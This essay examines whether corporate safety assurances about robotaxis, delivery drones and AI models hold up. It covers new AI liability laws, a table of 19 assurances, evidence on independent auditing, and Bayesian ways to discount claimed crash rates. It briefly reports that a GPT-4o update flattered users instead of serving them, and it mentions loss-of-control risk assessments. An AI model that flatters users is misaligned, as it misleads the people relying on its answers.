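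Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The ban therefore doesn't cover Sam Altman's statement about mental health or xAI's statement about sexualised images.

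The law exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Because a statement must meet both conditions, a reckless claim would not be exempt even if the executive sincerely believed it. The exemption is therefore narrower than the protection that sincerity gives in a securities-fraud suit.

Only the state attorney general can seek penalties. They apply to developers above the revenue threshold and can't exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours' revenue for even the smallest company affected. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and had no good-faith exemption, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In the worked example above, a 30% chance of a $1 million fine would deter only companies that stood to gain less than $300,000 from the false statement. Fines for several violations would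 add up to more, but the law doesn't say how to count violations when an executive repeats a claim.

SB 53 may have more effect on conditional promises, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can also be fined. The first public complaint alleged such a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required for a model with "High" ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had shown no such ability in its tests (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of independence, but said it was confident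 that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI wrote the framework, so it could have removed the ambiguity before the launch. If a developer can decide what its promise means in the same document that announces the release, the promise restricts the developer very little. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

In September the Midas Project complained a second time, this time that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). By then California was formally investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of the month it served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

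California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, the remedy will be the first real indication of what a company loses by giving a false assurance about advanced AI.

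### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also lets the state act against large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. When both states' bills were pending, MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that New York's gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's gave them 15 days.

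The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request, among other reasons. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million, close to the amount that would deter the unsafe company in the example. But this ground covers only what a company tells the regulator, so it doesn't apply to an executive's interview or blog post.

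### Does liability make executives say less?

A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary, objects that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, since saying nothing is safer than saying something a court might later call misleading. The public could then lose honest warnings along with the false assurances.

Research on financial disclosure gives this objection some support. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) found that technology companies issued more forecasts after the 1995 law protected them. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) examined 827 shareholder suits over disclosure and found that the companies sued gave out less information afterwards. But fear of a lawsuit can also make companies speak sooner. Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies gave investors advance notice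 of about 25% of very bad earnings results but less than 10% of other results. He attributed this partly to the risk of being sued for hiding bad news. All three studies concern financial information, and safety claims may not follow the same pattern.

Lawsuits have not noticeably deterred Musk from making safety claims. The California appeal and the Texas suit were pending when he showed shareholders the "85% less crashes" chart in November 2025. But he had won the California case in the lower court, so he may have seen little risk.

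OpenAI published many of its agents' failures, and California then sued it over cybersecurity incidents. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to disclose less. They could give fewer interviews, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

Liability could also affect what executives choose to know. Vogt and West are still defendants because they allegedly read the safety reports, while Barra is no longer a defendant because nobody could show she had seen the relevant details. A rule that punishes only deliberate or reckless falsehoods gives a chief executive a reason not to ask about safety problems. The negligence standard in the Boeing orders and the reasonableness test in SB 53 reduce that incentive, since it is hard to call an assurance reasonable if the executive never looked at the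 evidence.

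## Which features of an assurance predict that it will prove reliable?

On launch day, an observer has a company's assurance and any evidence published with it, but no public record of how the new system performs. If reliable assurances tend to share certain features, the observer could check for them then. The table lists the 19 assurances from the preceding cases that held up, partly held up or failed.

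| Speaker and date | Assurance | Type | Evidence offered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | Its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Comparative | Mileage by city, human benchmark, crash report numbers | Held up |
| Amazon, April 2022 | Its test flights have never injured anyone | Absolute | None | Held up |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2023 | They will red-team their models | Process | None at the time | Held up |
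| Google, July 2023 | It will publish safety reports (judged on Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Process | None at the time | Held up |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | It tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before launch | Process | Summary risk ratings | Held up |
| OpenAI, framework in force in 2026 | It will not release a model that misses its safety standard | Conditional | The published framework | Held up |
| Cruise, April and September 2023 | Its cars have 54%, later 65%, fewer collisions than human drivers | Comparative | A million miles and a benchmark it commissioned | Mixed |
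| X, January 2026 | Grok's account will no longer undress real people | Absolute | None | Mixed |
| Uber, December 2016 | A person monitors every car | Process | None | Failed |
| Tesla, October 2016 | Its cars have the hardware to drive themselves more safely than a person | Comparative | None | Failed |
| Swiss Post and Matternet, 2017 | A parachute will lower a failing drone gently | Absolute | A description of the design | Failed |
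| Cruise, April 2023 | Its driverless operations are safe | Absolute | A million miles | Failed |
| Cruise, April 2023 | It will keep reporting on its safety | Process | None | Failed |
| Amazon, November 2024 | No single failure can make the MK30 lose control | Absolute | 6,300 test flights, FAA approval | Failed |
| Amazon, November 2024 | The MK30 detects and avoids obstacles | Absolute | 6,300 test flights, FAA approval | Failed |
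| xAI, February 2025 | It will revise its safety framework within three months | Process | A draft | Failed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It builds for safety at every step | Process | The published framework | Failed |
| Tesla, July 2025 | A car on FSD is "10x safer" | Comparative | Quarterly crash figures with a mismatched benchmark | Failed |
| Waymo, November and December 2025 | A software update fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses | Absolute | "Successful validation", without data | Failed |

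About 30 other assurances cannot be tested, which makes that by far the most common verdict.

Most of the six assurances that held up were easy to keep, so counting kept promises favours companies that promise little. Amazon's drones hurt nobody on a remote test range, Google published a report that had no deadline, and OpenAI ran tests that it could finish in a week. Only Waymo claimed that a product was safer than a stated alternative, and only OpenAI's promise to hold back a substandard model is known to have stopped a launch.

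Absolute claims were the least reliable, with one of seven holding up, compared with three of seven process claims. This is partly because a single exception refutes an absolute claim such as "no single point of failure". The company making the assurance is a poor predictor, since Waymo, Amazon and OpenAI each made some assurances that held up and others that failed.

### Numbers and the data behind them

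Three of the comparative claims came with a number, an exposure and a benchmark. Waymo's held up, Cruise's was mixed and Tesla's "10x safer" failed, so giving a number doesn't make a claim more likely to be true, though it does make an error easier to find. Researchers refuted the "10x" claim within months because they could see that Tesla had compared its airbag crashes with milder crashes elsewhere. Tesla's 2016 promise about its hardware had no number, and settling it took almost ten years and an admission from Musk.

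Outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculation, and IIHS found almost the same reduction in injury crashes in its own comparison. Cruise's claim could also be partly checked, using the mileage it had to report to the state, and the Berkeley researchers who checked it got a much less favourable result. Baidu claims a reduction as large as Waymo's, but nobody outside the company can verify this.

The link between open data and reliability comes partly from how the verdicts are defined. An assurance is judged to have held up only if the record is complete enough to expose a failure, so a secretive company can't earn that verdict for a crash-rate claim, however safe its cars are. Companies with good records also have more reason to publish them, as signalling theory predicts. This matters less to an observer, who needs to know only whether published data are associated with safety, not whether publication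 caused it.

### Who does the checking

An outsider's backing is weak evidence for an assurance until an observer knows what the outsider examined and who hired them. Amazon had the FAA's approval for the MK30 when it made the two claims that failed. The agency had authorised the drone for deliveries, which is different from confirming that no single failure could bring it down. Cruise's benchmark came from researchers at two universities, but Cruise had commissioned their work. Waymo cited an outside audit of its remote assistance, but a remote assistant still gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

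Medical research offers a much larger sample for judging how funding affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). The result for harms, which is more relevant to safety assurances, was inconclusive because only four papers covered it.

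The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual quality checks, and they were better at hiding from participants and researchers who got which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the usual checks miss an industry bias. Some of the gap could arise because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work, but sponsorship may still affect a study that looks rigorous. Sponsored studies' conclusions were also less likely to agree with their results. Readers of a company's safety report therefore have reason to look at the figures before the summary.

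*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on whether changing who hires auditors makes their reports more honest. The experiment covered 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to submit yearly pollution audits. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than the readings would have cost. Repeat measurements showed that 29% of these audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

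For half the plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Another agency rechecked one in five readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution. The reforms were introduced together, so the researchers could not tell which part mattered most, and auditors of factory chimneys may behave differently from evaluators of AI models.

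The robotaxi cases fit this evidence reasonably well. The insurer-funded IIHS wasn't working for Waymo, whereas Cruise paid for the study behind its 65% figure. But Swiss Re worked with Waymo on its two studies, and the later IIHS result pointed in the same direction, so a company's involvement doesn't make a result wrong.

Independent testers can also examine a system before its launch. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in a simulation of a University of Michigan test track. The software passed 6 of 14 basic driving tasks and crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test also revealed that it could stop unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault its developers then corrected. A Tesla running FSD passed on the real track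 but attempted only two of the tasks. A test like this can catch a very bad system, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict which of two good systems will crash less on public roads.

### Testing on the people it will serve

AI-enabled medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans, are the large sample most similar to the cases in the table. The US Food and Drug Administration clears nearly all of them through a route that doesn't require testing on patients first. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 cleared devices to the agency's recall database. Sixty devices had at least one recall, and 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared this way.

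Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% range 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices were recalled, about 10% of unvalidated ones would be. The comparison adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information on clinical studies had a recall rate over time 1.39 times as high as devices with published studies, but the 95% range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes no difference. The study's statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, which may explain part of the gap between the two results. Both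 studies drew on the same agency's list of devices, so their samples are not independent. Clinically tested devices probably do have fewer recalls, but it is unclear how many fewer.

Lee and colleagues found an even larger difference between types of company. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of being recalled. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch faster. But the analysis did not adjust for how many units were in use, and faults are more likely to surface in widely used devices. Stock-market listing also does not distinguish Waymo from Cruise in the robotaxi cases, because both had listed parent companies.

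### Evidence from the same conditions

Waymo's claim about injury crashes is based on driverless operation in the same cities and on the same kinds of street that the claim covers. Several of the failed assurances relied on evidence from different conditions. The MK30's 6,300 test flights came before the software update that made two drones cut their own power. Waymo's cars had driven about 100 million miles before the update that caused the school bus fault. OpenAI tested the flattering GPT-4o update on real users, but the trial measured whether they liked the answers, not whether the answers were good for them.

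Uber is a counterexample to this predictor. Its test drives in Tempe matched the conditions of the crash almost perfectly, but Uber did not use the results to correct the software. Cruise also drove its million miles on the streets where its car later dragged a pedestrian, but such an event was too rare to show up in a million miles.

Medical imaging programs can perform very differently in different settings. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, found 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison between a program's performance on its developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% drop. A hospital that buys one program can't tell from the average where in that range it lies. The review covers papers from 2015 to 2019, so today's programs may lose less performance in new settings.

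### Claims about a repair

Waymo's overall claim held up, but its claim to have repaired one fault did not. X's January 2026 announcement of a repair to Grok was only partly true. Swiss Post and Matternet resumed flights after a drone failed in 2019, and another drone failed within months. However, NHTSA accepted Pony.ai's correction of its rounding errors as sufficient, and Microsoft curbed Bing's strangest replies by limiting conversation length.

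New repairs are hard to vouch for because there is little evidence yet of how they perform. Waymo has not said how many school bus encounters it used to validate its update. If it used 1,000 and saw no illegal passes, then by the rule of three the cars could still have been passing illegally in as many as 3 of every 1,000 encounters, and Waymo says its fleet has thousands of encounters a week. Microsoft's repair was easier to check because it removed an ability, and anyone could confirm that a conversation stopped after five turns. There is no quick way to confirm that a car will now recognise every stopped school bus.

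The space shuttle has a longer history of repairs. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated the risk of earlier flights using NASA's final risk model, which included everything the agency had learned in 30 years. The risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, and it fell substantially only after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents had exposed its main causes.

NASA's repairs after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents each left most of the risk in place. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), the redesign after *Challenger* cut the estimated chance of losing a crew by about 40%, and the changes after *Columbia* cut it by about 35%. Between the two accidents, NASA stopped using Freon when applying insulating foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a government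 directive. More foam then broke off and hit the shuttle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. A well-meant change can therefore make a system more dangerous without anyone noticing for years.

### Stopping, and owning up

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned launch, and its promise to hold back a substandard model is the only conditional promise in the table. Other companies' records of stopping are harder to interpret. Amazon paused all its drone deliveries in January 2025, but two of its drones hit the same crane that October. Aurora postponed its driverless trucks to finish its safety case, but outsiders can't tell whether the case was sound. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for one model in 2025 and dropped its promise to pause in 2026. Waymo has said it slows down for safety, but it kept driving near Austin's school buses against the district's wishes. Past restraint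 shows that a company was once willing to give something up, but these cases are too few and varied to show that it predicts reliable assurances.

Full reporting of earlier incidents has been a somewhat better predictor. Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports, and Tesla has redacted most of its crash narratives. Amazon's staff cleared away the wreckage of a 2021 crash before anyone could inspect it, and the company later made two claims about the MK30 that failed. But full reporting doesn't guarantee that the next assurance will be reliable. Waymo described its school bus fault in detail in a public recall filing, but the repair did not stop the illegal passes.

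The contents of an incident record may be more useful than its completeness. In the study by Ren, Fraser and Caiani, devices flagged by a tool for tracking safety problems were about four times as likely as other devices to be recalled over a given time, although the 95% range is very wide (1.01 to 13.1). An observer who finds earlier incidents of the kind that an assurance rules out has good reason to doubt the assurance.

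### Deadlines and rivals

Commercial pressure does little to predict whether an assurance will prove reliable, because nearly every company in the table had a rival or a deadline. Among the failures, Uber removed the second person from its test cars partly so that it could run more of them. Among the successes, OpenAI squeezed its GPT-4o tests into a week to meet a launch date, but its statement that it had run them was true. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing with Anthropic and Google.

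Comparisons between rocket programmes suggest that pressure matters. Benjamin and colleagues, whose work NASA funded, estimated the ratio of the real risk of early flights to the risk from causes the engineers already understood. The ratio was about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, 5 for the shuttle at the time of *Challenger*, 3 for the American Atlas rocket, and about 1 for the Delta rocket. But Delta also reused proven parts from an earlier rocket, so its good result may be due more to familiar technology than to a relaxed schedule. The estimates also depend on hindsight.

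Drug approvals provide a far larger sample, though there the time pressure is on regulators. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that agencies in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than similar drugs approved at other times.

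Popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them, but the American result remained after Cohen and colleagues allowed for market size. They also found no sign that companies had timed their weaker applications for a December decision. Other researchers have disputed earlier findings that formal review deadlines lead to unsafe approvals, so the question remains open. In practice, outsiders rarely know how rushed a launch was until employees talk, as they did two months after GPT-4o launched.

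### Why a sincere executive can be wrong

An executive who sounds certain may be sincere but still unreliable. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked senior finance executives, mostly at American companies, to forecast the stock market's return over the next year and to give a range they believed had an 80% chance of containing it. Across more than 13,300 forecasts collected over ten years, the return fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Even in the calmest quarters, it did so only 59% of the time.

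The executives' ranges were much too narrow. On average they spanned 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that after a miss, executives widened their next range considerably, but not by enough. The researchers also found that the executives were too sure of their forecasts, but that the forecasts were not too optimistic on average.

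Only 5% to 8% of the people surveyed each quarter replied, and they were forecasting a stock index, not the safety of a robotaxi. But Ben-David and colleagues found that the executives who were most overconfident about the market also gave overly narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, so chief executives may not be better judges of safety just because they know more about their own products than about the market. Kyle Vogt's lavish praise for the study behind Cruise's benchmark therefore adds nothing to the study's evidence.

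An executive's certainty can also come from information that becomes more favourable as it passes up the organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman described this problem as a member of the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the *Challenger* shuttle, which killed its crew of seven. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000, which would mean NASA could fly a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

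Estimates for the main engines alone varied in the same way:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA's managers | 1 in 100,000 |
| The manufacturer's engineers | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA's engineers | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

People with a smaller stake in the programme estimated a higher risk. Even the engineers who put the overall risk near 1 in 100 were probably too optimistic, since the later NASA analysis put the risk of the first flight at 1 in 12.

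Feynman traced how an engine could remain officially safe while the evidence got worse. NASA originally meant to certify an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing. It later applied this rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When inspectors found cracked turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made 1,375 seconds the limit, with no margin. Officials then argued that a cracked blade didn't count as a failure unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Each step had a plausible argument, and after each one managers could truthfully be told that the engine met its criteria.

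The seals that caused the accident had a similar history. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. Officials spoke of a "safety factor of three" because the damage had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests. They took the erosion as evidence of a safety margin when it was a warning, and each successful flight made the next one easier to approve.

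Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated to secure government funding, or may have believed their figure because communication with their engineers had broken down. The second could happen without anyone lying. If each of four layers of management passes on 70% of the warnings it receives, only 24% will reach the top, and the executive there may sincerely call the product safe.

People at several companies in the table had seen the problem. An Uber manager had warned about the test fleet, some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering model, and many Cruise employees knew about the dragging while the company was still misinforming reporters.

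Feynman also found a part of the programme where people took bad news seriously. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a sceptical customer would, and NASA investigated the origin of every error the group found. Feynman judged this work to be of the highest quality, though managers had recently suggested cutting it back to save money. An outsider can rarely tell whether a company has such a group, but can ask whether the people who test the product are free to publish what they find.

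### How much 19 cases can show

The 19 assurances come from about a dozen companies, with just over half from Cruise, Amazon and OpenAI. Many are included because an accident led to an investigation, so the share that failed is a poor guide to how often assurances fail in general. Anyone judging an assurance also knows which company gave it, and may judge a vague one more kindly if the company has a good record.

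With only 19 cases, a feature unrelated to reliability can easily look like a good predictor. If such a feature appears in two of the cases, the chance that both are among the six that held up is about 9%. If an observer tries eight such features, the chance that at least one appears only in cases that held up is about 52%. This is a version of the optimizer's curse, in which the best-looking of many options looks best partly because of luck.

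The features also tend to occur together. Waymo's claim about injury crashes has a number, checkable data, outside confirmation and evidence from matching conditions, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Tesla's "10x" claim lacked most of them.

Only the predictors with support beyond the table are therefore worth keeping. Checking by someone the company neither chose nor paid has the best support, from the Indian experiment and, less directly, from the sponsored trials. It predicts reliability only if the checker examined the same claim the executive is making. Data that outsiders can use to repeat the calculation are also worth keeping, despite the circularity in the verdicts, because they make independent checking possible. So is evidence from the same conditions and software version as the launch, which is supported by the imaging studies and more weakly by the device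 recalls.

A claim about a recent repair deserves extra doubt because it has less experience behind it, though the cases alone would not establish this. Deadline pressure probably makes products less safe, but it is too common and too well hidden to help an observer choose between two assurances. A bare number, a confident tone and a past pause are not useful predictors. Full reporting of incidents has not been shown to indicate reliability, but a company that has hidden an incident has given outsiders a reason to distrust any later assurance they cannot check.

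## How much should an observer discount an assurance?

Before hearing an assurance, an observer usually expects a certain level of safety, for instance that a new robotaxi will crash about as often as human drivers do. The discount is how far the observer moves from the company's claim back towards that expectation. Two standard calculations can quantify it, one for a bare statement such as "we are safe" and one for a claimed crash rate. The examples use illustrative inputs because nobody has measured how often safe and unsafe companies make particular statements.

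### Weighing a statement

A statement is evidence of safety only if safe companies are more likely than unsafe ones to make it. The likelihood ratio is the share of safe companies that make the statement divided by the share of unsafe companies that do. If 95% of safe companies and 90% of unsafe ones say "we are safe", the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06.

The observer then converts the belief that a company's cars are safe into odds, where "safe" means that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. A 50% belief is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by the ratio gives 1.06 to 1, which is a probability of 1.06/2.06, or 51%. The assurance has raised the belief by about one percentage point.

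Suppose 60% of safe companies and 10% of unsafe ones publish data that outsiders confirm. A safe company is then six times as likely as an unsafe one to publish such data, so even odds that a company is safe become 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

| What the observer sees | Safe companies | Unsafe companies | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company says "we are safe" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
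| It doesn't say so | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 33% |
| It publishes data that outsiders confirm | 60% | 10% | 6 | 86% |
| No such data exist | 40% | 90% | 0.44 | 31% |

The result depends mostly on how easily an unsafe company could get an outsider to confirm its data. If 30% of unsafe companies could do so, perhaps by hiring someone friendly, the ratio would fall from 6 to 2 and the belief would reach only 67%. The starting belief matters too. With a ratio of 6, confirmed data would raise a 20% belief to 60% and an 80% belief to 96%.

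Repetition adds very little. If ten executives at one company each say "we are safe", they are probably relying on the same briefing, so their statements together count for little more than one. An observer who treated the statements as independent would instead multiply by 1.06 ten times and arrive at 63%.

### Shrinking a claimed rate

When a company claims a rate, such as "50% fewer injury crashes than human drivers", the observer can estimate how much of the difference is real. Insurers do this routinely. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year, when the average driver has 0.2. The best forecast for that driver is probably somewhere in between, because good drivers are sometimes unlucky. Insurers calculate it as a weighted average:

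estimate = Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (expected rate)

Z is the credibility of the record, from 0 to 1, and 1 − Z is the discount.

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi has had two in its first million. The company truthfully reports a 50% reduction. The observer's prior, or starting expectation, is that the system crashes as often as human drivers, with wide uncertainty. A gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 4 expresses this. Its mean is 4/4 = 1, which represents the human rate, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.3 and 2.2 times that rate. This prior carries the same weight as having already watched the system drive a million miles and crash four times, as human drivers would have.

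The update, which the actuarial textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* derives from Bayes' theorem, takes two additions:

- Add the observed crashes to the shape: 4 + 2 = 6.
- Add the crashes that human drivers would have had to the rate: 4 + 4 = 8.

The new mean is 6/8, or 0.75 times the human rate, so the estimated reduction is 25%. With 20 crashes in ten million miles, the company would again claim a 50% reduction, but the mean would be (4 + 20)/(4 + 40), or 0.55, so the estimated reduction would be about 45%.

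The weighted average gives the same answers. The textbook's formula is Z = n/(n + K), where n measures experience, here as the number of crashes that human drivers would have had, and K is the variation due to chance divided by the real variation between systems. The chance variation is 1 per expected crash for a Poisson count, and the real variation is 4/4², or 0.25, under the gamma prior, so K is 4. After one million miles, n is 4 and Z is 4/8, so the observer discounts the claimed reduction by half. After ten million, n is 40 and Z is 40/44, so the discount is 9%.

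The calculation also gives the observer a 57% probability, before any driving, that the system is at least as safe as human drivers. That probability rises to 81% after the first million miles and over 99% after ten million.

Observers with different priors will disagree, mainly while the record is short:

| Starting expectation | Shape, rate | Estimated reduction after 2 crashes in 1 million miles | After 20 crashes in 10 million miles |
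|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as humans | 4, 4 | 25% | 45% |
| As safe as humans, held loosely | 1, 1 | 40% | 49% |
| As safe as humans, held firmly | 16, 16 | 10% | 36% |
| 50% more crashes than humans | 6, 4 | 0% | 41% |
| 50% fewer crashes than humans | 2, 4 | 50% | 50% |

After one million miles, the estimated reduction ranges from zero to 50%, depending on the prior. After ten million, it ranges from 36% to 50%. The prior hardly matters with a record as long as Waymo's. Waymo (2026) reports 183 injury crashes over about 270 million miles and estimates that human drivers would have had 1,024, which makes the reduction 82%. The estimate remains 82% under the first prior in the table and falls to 81% under the firmly held one.

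An observer who wants a target can use an older actuarial rule, also described by Mahler and Dean, for how many events a record needs before it gets full weight. A record needs 96 events for a 95% chance of coming within 20% of the true rate, the same number Kalra and Paddock used for deaths. It needs 1,537 for the same chance of coming within 5%. At four crashes per million miles, 96 crashes would take 24 million miles and 1,537 would take 384 million.

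Credibility weighting corrects only for luck. If the right benchmark were two crashes per million miles instead of four, human drivers would have had 20 crashes in ten million miles, and the company's 20 would show no reduction. An observer should therefore correct the benchmark before applying the weighting, as researchers did when they cut Tesla's tenfold advantage to about threefold. If the company may have picked its best city or quarter, the observer should reduce the estimated safety advantage further.

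### New cities and new software

A crash record reflects the streets and software in use when it was collected, and a launch often changes both. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, published in June 2026, addresses what an insurer should charge when an operator enters a city where it has never driven. It starts with ordinary credibility weights for four of Waymo's cities, which blend each city's crash rate with the four-city average of 5.6 crashes per million miles. The rates cover crashes reported to NHTSA, many of them minor, so they can't be compared with the injury benchmark above.

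| City | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

These weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record gets half the weight, compared with one million in the worked example. One reason is that the paper weighs each city against Waymo's other cities, which are a better guide than human drivers. The paper also measures how much the crash rate varied between quarters and software versions within a city, whereas the worked example assumes a constant rate. Some of that variation may come from errors in the mileage, which was estimated from Waymo's published totals. Even so, an observer who allows only for luck will trust a record too soon if the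 system keeps changing.

For a city with no record, the paper bases its forecast on the records of the most similar cities. It divides seven cities into 5,239 cells, each about 460 metres across, and describes each cell by its roads, junctions, population and past fatal crashes. A small neural network learns to place cells with similar human crash rates close together. Averaging the cells gives each pair of cities a similarity score, where 1 means identical. Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, so a forecast for Boston draws on San Francisco's record. A city unlike any other would get the general average with a wide range around it.

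The model also includes a separate effect on the crash rate for each software version, since a new release can change the risk suddenly. But about 99% of the crash records carry the same version label, so they provide little information about how versions differ.

The forecasts look far too low. The medians are 1.2 crashes per million miles for Boston, 1.0 for Denver and 0.7 for Miami, but the lowest rate in any city with a record is 2.9. The likely cause is that the paper's formula for a new city leaves out the software effect, which multiplies the rate by about six for the version that nearly all the cars run. Restoring it would raise the medians to about 7 for Boston, 6 for Denver and 4 for Miami, in line with the existing cities. Miami's range, 0.05 to 11.3, is more useful than its median because it shows that the model can predict almost nothing about Miami's rate before the cars arrive.

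The paper tested its approach by predicting crashes in each of the four cities from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than one that gave every city the same rate. But the learned similarity scores did no better than treating all cities as equally similar, and simulations suggested that detecting any advantage would take about a dozen cities. For now, an observer loses little by using the average of earlier cities with a wide margin.

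A simpler method counts old miles at a fraction of their value. Suppose a company with 20 crashes in ten million miles moves to a new city, and the observer counts the old record at a quarter. That leaves 5 crashes where human drivers would have had 10. With the original prior, the estimated crash rate is (4 + 5)/(4 + 10), or 64% of the human rate. This is a 36% reduction, compared with 45% if the old record counted in full. Counting it at a tenth gives a 25% reduction. The observer must judge what fraction to use, just as conservative Bayesian inference requires a judgement about whether an update did any harm.

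Koopman, much like Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, would give a system's earlier safety record no weight after a major software update. He told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that companies should "reset the odometer". Waymo replied that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review. Its injury record has stayed good through many updates, which is a reason to give the earlier record some weight for ordinary crashes. For a specific behaviour that an update has changed, such as stopping for school buses, a weight of zero is much closer to right.

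### When there is no rate

Most AI developers don't publish a failure rate that an observer could adjust, but the observer can still turn the assurance into a forecast and check it later.

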